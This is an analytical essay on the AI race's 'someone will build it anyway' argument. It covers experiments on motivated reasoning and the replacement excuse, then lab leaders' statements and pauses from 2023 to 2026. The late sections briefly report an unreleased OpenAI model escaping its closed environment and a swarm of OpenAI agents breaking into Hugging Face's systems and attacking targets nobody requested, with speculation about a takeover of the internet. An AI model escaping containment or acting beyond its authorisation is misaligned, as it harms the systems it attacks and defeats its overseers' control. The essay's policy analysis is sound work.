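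Small distortions can add up even when nobody does anything that looks unreasonable. If wishful choices about which tests to run, when to stop and how to read the results each lowered the risk estimate by a quarter, a true risk of 6 percent would be estimated at about 2.5 percent.

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who may reason differently from professionals with established procedures. But Hutmacher and colleagues cite evidence that clinical psychologists also favour information that fits their preferred diagnosis. They also report that feedback about bias and rewards for accuracy can reduce motivated reasoning at least somewhat, so a well-designed review could plausibly do better than these participants.

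### Other explanations for the same conduct

A developer can release a risky model even if no one there has misjudged the risk. The simplest explanation in that case is that people respond to incentives. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who expects AI to destroy the world whether or not they help build it. The job offers a very large salary and time with important people, and quitting would hardly change the danger, so the engineer can stay without believing that the model is safe.

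The companion argues that this explanation is overdone and puts more weight on optimism and on people getting used to extreme risks. It says that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI causing a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. It suggests that some AI leaders understand the danger in the abstract without really feeling it, but admits that this is a guess.

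Amodei's figure is also evidence against the crudest charge of motivated reasoning, since someone who wanted to deny the danger would be unlikely to choose such a high number. But the figure covers AI in general, and a person could sincerely believe it and still be too optimistic about the particular model their company wants to release next month.

Others may simply believe the competitor argument. David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants governments to stop the race, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "demonstrably false" that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He thinks the chief executives are frightened of what they are building and would like the race defused, but mostly don't believe it can be. Krueger thinks they are mistaken, because governments could restrict the supply of chips. If he is right,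 the executives have misjudged politics, and better safety tests wouldn't change their minds. He also attributes the race partly to the desire for money and to some people's wish to see AI replace humanity.

People may also feel that their own choice changes nothing. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized it was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This is weaker than the competitor argument, because he doesn't say in that remark that his taking part will make AI safer. Someone who thinks this way may never estimate the risk, since the answer wouldn't change what they did.

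These explanations can all be true of one company, or even one person. An executive might join the race for strategic reasons, grow rich from it, and become less and less willing to hear that the latest model is dangerous.

Critics of the companies have motives too. Someone who has spent years warning about AI, or has raised money or written a book based on those warnings, has something to lose if the models turn out to be safe. Critics may consider falsely reassuring the public the worst mistake, so they will tend to ask "must I believe this?" when a model passes its tests. They may play down what people would lose if useful AI arrived later. They may also be tempted to accuse developers of motivated reasoning, because this lets them dismiss the competitor argument without checking its premises.

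Researchers who study bias can be biased too. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) accepts that social psychologists have reason to watch for liberal bias in their own field. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people's values affect their beliefs about risk, notes that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. He adds that we may notice motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with us.

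The two sides' biases don't necessarily cancel out. Critics can challenge how a developer interprets its results, but the developer usually chooses which tests to run and how much outsiders see. If its staff avoided a test because they feared the answer, even a suspicious critic may have no result to challenge.

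## Experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it

Most of the experiments on motivated reasoning involved people with no rival. Economists have come closer to the competitor argument by studying how people justify a selfish act by saying that someone else would otherwise do it. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) call this the replacement excuse in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. Experimenters usually offer people money to cause a real harm and vary whether they are pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether the harm happens.

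### Mice, markets and repetition

In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which people could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Of those who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 72 percent of the sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

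But the people who decided alone had one chance to take the money, while those who bargained had ten. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences in a study with 666 participants, 62 of whom only rated how acceptable the choice was. Taking the money, up to 20 Swiss francs, now cancelled a 60-franc donation for surgery on a leprosy patient. The table gives the share of people who accepted 10 francs or less at least once:

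| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining with a partner | 42% | 75% |

When people who bargained and people who decided alone had the same number of rounds, their choices did not differ significantly. Repetition mattered because many people wavered. Of the 98 who decided alone ten times, 57 changed their price at least once. Of those 57, 89 percent would take 10 francs or less in their least scrupulous round, but only 42 percent would in their most scrupulous. Bartling and colleagues suggest that behaving well in one round may have made people feel entitled to lapse in another. AI developers also decide repeatedly whether to release doubtful models, so a developer that usually holds them back may still release one eventually.

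This dispute has little bearing on the replacement excuse, though, because either bargainer could save the donation by refusing the deal, and nobody else was waiting to make it.

Falk and Szech also ran larger markets and took falling prices as a further sign of moral decay. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, tested this with 640 students and found that prices depended mostly on whether there were more sellers or more buyers. People's concern about the harm showed in how many trades they made, so a low price is poor evidence that traders have stopped caring.

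### When one vote is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time between €10 and nothing, and if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6 percent took the money, and every group's mice died. Of 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money. (The figures for people deciding alone match the 2013 experiment exactly, so this is probably the same comparison group.) The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), but it may understate the effect, since people in groups were choosing whether to kill eight mice instead of one.

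The excuse rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose someone would give up €40 to save the mice. That person would refuse the €10 when deciding alone. In a group, refusing helps only if the other seven refuse too. If the person puts the chance of that at 10 percent, refusing is worth 0.1 × €40, or €4, so taking the €10 looks better. Participants behaved roughly this way, taking the money more often when they thought their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14 percent wouldn't take it however certain they were that the mice would die anyway.

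Participants overestimated their power to save the mice. Their median estimate of the chance that all seven others would refuse was about 10 percent. Since only 41.4 percent of people refused, the real chance was about 0.2 percent. People looking for an excuse might be expected to make the opposite error and exaggerate how replaceable they were.

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that supports children with cancer. People were again more selfish in groups. When they played a second time, people in groups became even more selfish, but people who decided alone did not. In another version, group members chose one after another, and once somebody had taken the money, hardly anyone after them refused it. The excuse may therefore be most tempting to a developer when a rival is already selling a comparable model.

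### A market in which anyone can step in

AI companies compete for the same customers, and Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, built a market that works in a similar way. Five buyers and five sellers traded one unit at a time. Each trade earned the pair some money and cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. The first trades gave the pair up to €3.80 to share, but the last ones gave them only 20 cents. Ziegler and colleagues ran three versions, with 100 people in each:

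| Most units one person could trade | Could one person's refusal reduce total trading? | Share of possible trades made | Share of people who attempted the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 | Yes | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 (the whole market) | No | 99% | 83% |

In the last three trades of the third market, traders cancelled €4.50 of donations to share 60 cents. When the same people decided alone, only 9 percent were willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents.

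Most people joined in these trades, although a few callous traders could have made them all. Even among those who cared more than the median participant about the donations, 72 percent attempted the 20-cent trades. Ziegler and colleagues also formed groups only of people with middling concern for the charity, and told the members so. These groups still made 99.8 percent of the possible trades.

To find out whether beliefs about other traders caused this, Ziegler and colleagues gave people different information just before the thirteenth trade. Some saw results from an earlier session in which nearly everyone had tried to make that trade, and they expected about seven other people to try. Others saw results from a session in which nobody had tried, and they expected fewer than four. Among those who had to move first, 70 percent of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44 percent of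 the second. This is the best evidence that people act differently when they believe they are replaceable, because the experimenters changed the belief and kept the rules the same.

The excuse didn't much change what people thought was right. Participants guessed how most others in their session would rate cancelling a €1.50 donation for €1, with a bonus for guessing correctly. After each of the three markets, the average answer was at least somewhat inappropriate, though a little less so than for doing the same thing outside a market. Falk and colleagues quote a similar view from Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in hiding Enron's losses. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

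Participants who had traded in markets with several units also underestimated how much other people cared about the donations, apparently because they had watched others trade and took this for indifference. Developers could make the same mistake about a rival that releases a model only because it expects someone else to release one if it doesn't.

Some people will even pay for the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues report that in an experiment from Falk and Szech's 2016 paper, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, almost a third of participants paid to make their own choice less likely to decide the outcome. This paper predates the mouse study, which has the same title.

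### Merely mentioning the excuse

In the unlimited market, the excuse was true or nearly true. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested what happens when someone only suggests it. They surveyed 2,369 people, chosen to represent the German population. Each person made three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between flying from Munich to Paris and taking the train, which cost €25 more and emitted 156 kilograms less carbon dioxide. For a randomly chosen fifth of participants, one of the three choices had real consequences. If it was the Paris trip, picking the flight earned them €25, and picking the train paid for a 156-kilogram cut in emissions elsewhere.

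Some participants read that the flight would take place anyway and that "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead." They chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who read nothing extra. A similar sentence made people 5.4 points more likely to choose an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one, though this effect was only marginally significant. For apples, such a sentence had no clear effect on whether people chose those from New Zealand or Germany. Neutral information about the products made no significant difference. By chance, the people who read these excuses were less educated than those who read nothing extra, and Danzer and Holzmann adjusted for this.

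The excuse that the product would otherwise go to waste worked better. Telling people that the seat might stay empty, or that the shop might throw the goods away, increased choices of the less green option by 8 to 12 points for all three products. An AI company that has already paid to train a model may be similarly reluctant to waste it, whatever its rivals are doing.

Both excuses also raised estimates of the share of people who would fly. The estimate rose by 3.7 points among those who read that someone else might take the flight, perhaps only because they took the sentence as a hint about other travellers. It rose by 6 points among those who read that the seat might stay empty. That sentence hints at the opposite, so the increase looks more like self-justification.

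A later version of this study, in Holzmann's dissertation *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), again reports that both excuses increased selfish choices. A follow-up experiment showed that the effects can last and that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others had chosen did not reliably undo them.

Holzmann also ran a market in which a second buyer could take whatever the first one left. Total purchases rose, mainly because second buyers took what was left, not because first buyers used the excuse to take more. Sharing the market also lowered support for a carbon price by about 5 percentage points when the revenue went into the state budget, but not when it went to participants or environmental projects. This suggests that people who can be replaced may not always want a rule that binds everyone, even though the competitor argument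 gives them a reason to want one.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree most about norms. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), the first version of Bartling and Özdemir's paper, reported that people did not use the replacement excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, and were more inclined to use it where no norm existed. The published version says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. In Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market, people recognised a norm and broke it anyway.

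One possible reason is that "norm" can mean what people approve of or what they do. The traders could see others breaking the norm in one trade after another, so they stopped expecting restraint even though disapproval remained. This fits the group experiment in which people took turns, where one selfish choice was enough to end nearly all restraint. Danzer and Holzmann's results also suggest that approval isn't the main cause. The replacement excuse led more people to fly without making flying seem significantly more acceptable, and it made apples from New Zealand seem more acceptable without clearly leading more people to choose them.

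The strength of the norm may matter too. Ziegler and colleagues' participants considered cancelling a donation somewhat inappropriate, and people might be less likely to break a norm against something worse. But some people break strong norms as well. In the leprosy study, 61 of the 62 people who rated the choice expected others to call taking the money inappropriate, most often "very" inappropriate, and 41 percent of those who decided alone in a single round would still do it for 10 francs or less.

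The number of competitors could explain why Holzmann's first buyers held back while the traders didn't. Each trader had four competitors on the same side of the market, any of whom could make every remaining trade, so a trader could be fairly sure that someone else would make any trade they passed up. Someone with only one competitor can't be as sure of this, and may also feel that it would be unfair to leave that competitor with nothing.

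If the same holds for AI, an industry norm against releasing dangerous models would do little once developers saw their rivals break it. Limits on each trader worked better. When each person could trade at most three units, 32 percent attempted the 20-cent trades, compared with 83 percent without that limit, although both groups disapproved of such trading about equally. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommend individual limits, and warn that a cap on the total can backfire because it leaves everyone replaceable. A cap on AI companies' total computing use, with tradable allowances, would have the same flaw.

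### What these experiments leave open about AI companies

Participants in these experiments knew what harm they would do, so nobody could take the €10 and decide that the mouse would probably survive. The experiments measured what people did, what they considered acceptable and what they expected of others, but not how dangerous they thought a product was. They show that people who expect to be replaced will accept more harm, which is like a developer raising its risk tolerance, but not that the excuse lowers anyone's risk estimate.

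The excuse might even help keep the estimate of harm honest. Someone who can say "it will happen anyway" has less need to pretend that it won't do any harm. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, traders were about as accurate as spectators with nothing to gain at predicting how many others would trade, and they still admitted that the trades were wrong. But if people accept a belief on less evidence when doubting it seems likely to hurt them, developers who would lose ground to a rival by delaying should be too quick to believe a model is safe. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from these experiments which is stronger.

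The replacement in these experiments was also no worse than the person replaced. The mouse died in the same way whoever took the money. Falk and colleagues treat the claim that a replacement would be less scrupulous as a refined version of the argument. They cite Boris Johnson, who said in 2016 that if Britain stopped arming Saudi Arabia, other countries would supply the arms with "nothing like the same compunctions". They suspect that such claims are often mere excuses. Still, a worse replacement is a better reason to go ahead than an equally bad one, so these experiments test a weaker argument than the one AI developers make.

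Acting selfishly often added nothing to the harm, either. If one person in a group of eight had already doomed the mice, a second person who took the money killed no more of them. But a second dangerous AI model usually adds some risk, as in the worked release decision. Someone could therefore defend the traders in the unlimited market because refusing would have saved almost no mice, and still object when a developer with little displacement uses the same excuse. As with the AI race experiment, the percentages are also weak evidence of how often a company would give in.

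An experiment could close much of this gap by measuring the risk estimate separately from the decision. Participants would read a report on safety tests of a product and decide whether to release it. The evidence would be mixed, so that people could honestly disagree about it. Releasing would earn them €10, but if the product turned out to be dangerous, the experimenters would cancel a €50 donation to charity. Suppose the experimenters wrote the report so that a careful reader should put the chance of danger at 20 percent. They would then assign people at random to one of three groups:

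- no rival
- a rival whose product is equally dangerous, and who releases it if the participant doesn't
- a rival whose product is twice as dangerous, and who releases it if the participant doesn't

In the two groups with a rival, releasing their own product would keep the rival's off the market. Everyone would estimate how likely their own product was to be dangerous, with a bonus for accuracy. They would also state the highest risk at which they would still release it.

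The rival's presence gives no information about the participant's product, so the average risk estimate should be the same in all three groups, but the tolerance for risk should differ. With a 40 percent chance of danger from the rival, even someone who cared only about the charity should release a product that carries a 20 percent chance. If people in the third group released more often but still put the risk at 20 percent, they would be making a strategic judgment consistent with the competitor argument. If they put it at 12 percent, the rival would have changed how they read the evidence.

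The experiment would need to rule out an innocent explanation, that people might take a rival's dangerous product as a clue about such products in general. Spectators with nothing to gain could read the same report and the same facts about the rival, and their estimates would show how strong a clue it seemed to be. Half of the participants could also learn about the rival only after giving a first estimate, which they could then revise. If estimates typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, the experimenters would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point drop.

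AI companies could try a smaller version on themselves by giving the same test report to two sets of reviewers and telling only one set when a rival plans to launch.

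## What lab leaders have said, 2023 to 2026

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have all cited rivals when explaining what they build, but few have offered evidence that those rivals are careless. From 2023 to 2025 the leaders usually said that AI was coming whatever they did. In 2026 several began asking governments to slow the whole industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their own training.

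### Rivals named and unnamed, 2023 to 2025

These are six of the clearer statements from the first three years. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind.

| Statement | Reason given | Rival | Evidence about the rival | Claim about the speaker's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to ABC News, March 2023 | Others will build AI with fewer safety limits | Unnamed | None | OpenAI sets limits that others won't |
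| Musk to Fox News, April 2023 | The leaders can't be trusted, so there should be a third option | OpenAI and Google | His talks with Larry Page, and a complaint that OpenAI trains its AI to lie | An AI curious about the universe would probably spare humanity |
| Amodei to the Senate, July 2023 | A careful company can lead by example | Unnamed "bad actors" | None about a particular developer | Anthropic puts its safety methods into its best models |
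| Zuckerberg's open letter, July 2024 | China will get the models anyway, so secrecy only handicaps America | China | Its skill at espionage | Open models are safer because more people inspect them |
| Hassabis on Google's blog, February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI | Unnamed | None | Google weighs benefits against risks |
| Amodei on the ChinaTalk podcast, February 2025 | A close rival has weak safeguards | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer | Anthropic's own test of DeepSeek's model | Other models that Anthropic tested did better |

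Only the last of these is based on a test of the rival's model. Amodei said that DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, and that nothing seemed to block such answers, though he didn't think the model was dangerous yet. A month earlier, he had written in an essay that DeepSeek's performance was close to that of American models seven to ten months older. So he had some evidence that the rival was both close and less careful, but he was describing his own company's test of a competitor while arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

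Careless rivals were part of Altman's case for regulation in 2023, but by 2025 he was citing a close rival, China, to argue against it. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any widely used model of similar capability. A dangerous model could meet that standard if the others were worse. He also proposed that the government license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that America's lead over China was not large, and that making companies get approval before a release would be disastrous for that lead.

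In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. That July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. His argument that xAI would be safer relied on a guess about what a future AI would want, and he offered no way to check the guess.

Zuckerberg's reasons became more commercial. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being late to superintelligence. This argument doesn't depend on rivals being less careful. Hassabis wrote his post with James Manyika, another Google executive, as Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. They cited competition between countries to explain the change.

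In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company went ahead with the release once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the release by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. The two accounts suggest different reasons for the delay. Worry that Claude might be unsafe would have required Anthropic to learn more about the model, while worry about speeding up the race would only have required it to wait for someone else to release first.

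OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while Claude was still unreleased. This supports the premise that someone will build it anyway, since a rival released a comparable product within months despite Anthropic's restraint. It also shows that a developer that waits can lose public recognition, because ChatGPT became the product that most people associated with AI.

The idea of a collective slowdown also predates 2026. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it was becoming more cautious as AGI came closer, and that the leading projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. It added that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them.

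Lab leaders treated a general slowdown as something for later, or as impossible. In a 2025 interview Amodei said he didn't advocate stopping the technology, because America's adversaries would carry on and because investors with trillions of dollars would oppose anyone who proposed it. The second obstacle would remain even if every company in the race were equally careful.

### From "we can't" to "help us", January to July 2026

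At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis appeared together and both said they would prefer slower progress. Amodei said he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If America stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out. Hassabis said in a separate interview that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

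Amodei's statement was more specific than most, because he named the obstacle and said what would change it. Neither man accused the other of carelessness. If they were right that they could reach an agreement, the competitor argument between American companies is mostly a coordination problem, and only the Chinese rival makes it hard to solve.

A month later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competitors in general when he explained to TIME why the company had dropped its promise not to train stronger models unless it already had adequate safeguards. He said that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training, and that commitments by one company made little sense if competitors were blazing ahead. He relied on the first premise, that others would build the models anyway, and on the third, that Anthropic does more good inside the race than outside it. He gave no evidence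 about how any particular competitor would behave if Anthropic stopped.

In June, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, and planned to help build the means for a credible pause. OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Anthropic chief Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He worried that governments, on which any common slowdown depends, would act too slowly.

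In July 2026, employees of the AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress, by agreement or law, so that safety work can keep up. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

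They relied on the first premise and tried to create a better option, so that the fifth premise, that there isn't one, would no longer hold. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't name a careless rival or claim that their own models were safe.

Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally and that surviving would require a coordinated slowdown.

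Axios gave this situation its usual name in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge would help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would race even if a thousand of its rivals' employees had signed. The tools the signatories asked for would help in either game, since inspectors can detect cheating and a government can punish it. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) said the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

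Critics replied at once. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed their charges, including virtue signalling, naivety about China and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. The last charge is the hardest for people as senior as Amodei and Pachocki to answer, because they have some power over what their companies train. It is less fair to the junior signatories, because an engineer who refuses to work on a model is about as replaceable as the traders in the unlimited market.

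### OpenAI slows first

OpenAI soon slowed down, which the July signatories had described as very hard. It paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was running in, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also slowed the release of Astra, its next model, after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman was referring to the risk from OpenAI's own model, rather than a rival's plans, when he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

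Anthropic's rival had stopped some training. Anthropic, which has usually sounded more cautious, said in the same week that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. That may have been correct, since the two companies' models had different problems, but a careful rival's pause didn't by itself lead Anthropic to pause.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Three days later Pachocki published an essay saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that he called racing forward at all costs absurd. Because of the qualifier "much longer", his claim about scaling is consistent with a release the same week, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the models safe in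 any strong sense.

Some of Anthropic's staff were blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on September 8 that he was leaving because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account of the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but chose to stay. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

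That Friday, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei called for a slowdown the next day, September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

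Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if this one had happened to it. He didn't use the incident to argue that Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI. In the original form of the competitor argument, a rival's accident is a reason to stay ahead of that rival. Amodei treated it as evidence about his own company's models, which is reasonable if the companies train their models in similar ways.

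His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

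Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did. It made the second and third depend on other people.

Amodei also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument does not depend on rivals, and it is in some tension with Anthropic's founding argument that its models were worth building because safety researchers could learn from them. It also applies only to technical research. Legislators and diplomats could have used the extra years even if the models were weak, and in the same passage Amodei says that more time for public deliberation is surely good.

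The replies came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development, and had just told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Berkowitz reported no reply from Zuckerberg.

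In their replies, none of the three men named a rival or a date, or promised to stop anything. It is easy to agree in public, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Still, the replies make it harder for each of these men to use the familiar excuse that the others would never agree to slow down.

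David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt. Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same qualms catch up.

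The two complaints conflict, because if slowing down lets China win the race, a company that accepted the dare would do harm. But the dare is a fair test of whether the companies mean what they say, and Anthropic gave an answer of sorts only eleven weeks later.

### What Anthropic gave up

In October, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to a row over a leaked AI safety bill. The best documented of the nine concerns the Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had them in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. In the meantime it let a few partners use them to defend computer systems. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports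 that Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

Mythos is another case of a developer holding back a finished model. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after customers could buy it. A rival nearly caught up, as the first premise predicts, but not during the four months Anthropic waited. At least for this ability, the delay seems to have given defenders a head start without giving China the lead. But the comparison relies on Anthropic's account of both models, and it doesn't show how much GLM's makers learned from American models.

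On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei explained the strategy behind Anthropic at length and disclosed a voluntary delay at an earlier stage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models would need better alignment and security than it then had. It therefore put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

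Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining was mainly meant to guard the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern that one had occurred (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Constantin reported that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

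Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. This assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have made full use of the six weeks and that its rivals kept going at full speed.

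The second assumption is doubtful. Altman and Brockman wrote on the same day that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". One commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that OpenAI lost about as much time in the autumn as Anthropic will lose by January. If so, neither has fallen behind the other. Google DeepMind may have gained on both, since on November 29 it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

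Anthropic made other changes besides the delay. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse, and some launches slipped. Over recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at improving later models. Moving that many people is harder to fake than a gap in a training schedule, because the engineers involved would know if it hadn't happened.

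Another commenter asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks refining them anyway. Somebody replied that a fake pause announced this publicly would invite a whistleblower. That risk offers some protection against an outright lie, but not against the company presenting a gap already in its schedule as a safety delay. Outsiders would need to see the schedule from before the decision to know whether that happened.

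ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on November 5 that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a developer that stopped for six weeks in a year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as before. Amodei had said in September that progress under pacing would still seem fast, so the speedup doesn't break a promise, but it makes the sacrifice look smaller.

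### The race to the top

Amodei has always described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using the market to make others copy them. In the November essay, he denied that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He wrote that if Anthropic followed this strategy, the overall risk from AI would be lower than if the company didn't exist, which is the right comparison to make.

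He gave an example of how the copying works. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, and he is well placed to see it. But he didn't say which practices had spread this way, and a company that becomes interested in a practice hasn't necessarily adopted it.

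Amodei conceded that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field, but he added in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. In October he had said that it works only for a company at the frontier. These remarks are compatible because several companies can be at the frontier while only one leads. Together they imply that Anthropic needs to stay at the frontier but doesn't need to lead, so a six-week delay would do fairly little harm to its mission, even where it loses the company substantial revenue.

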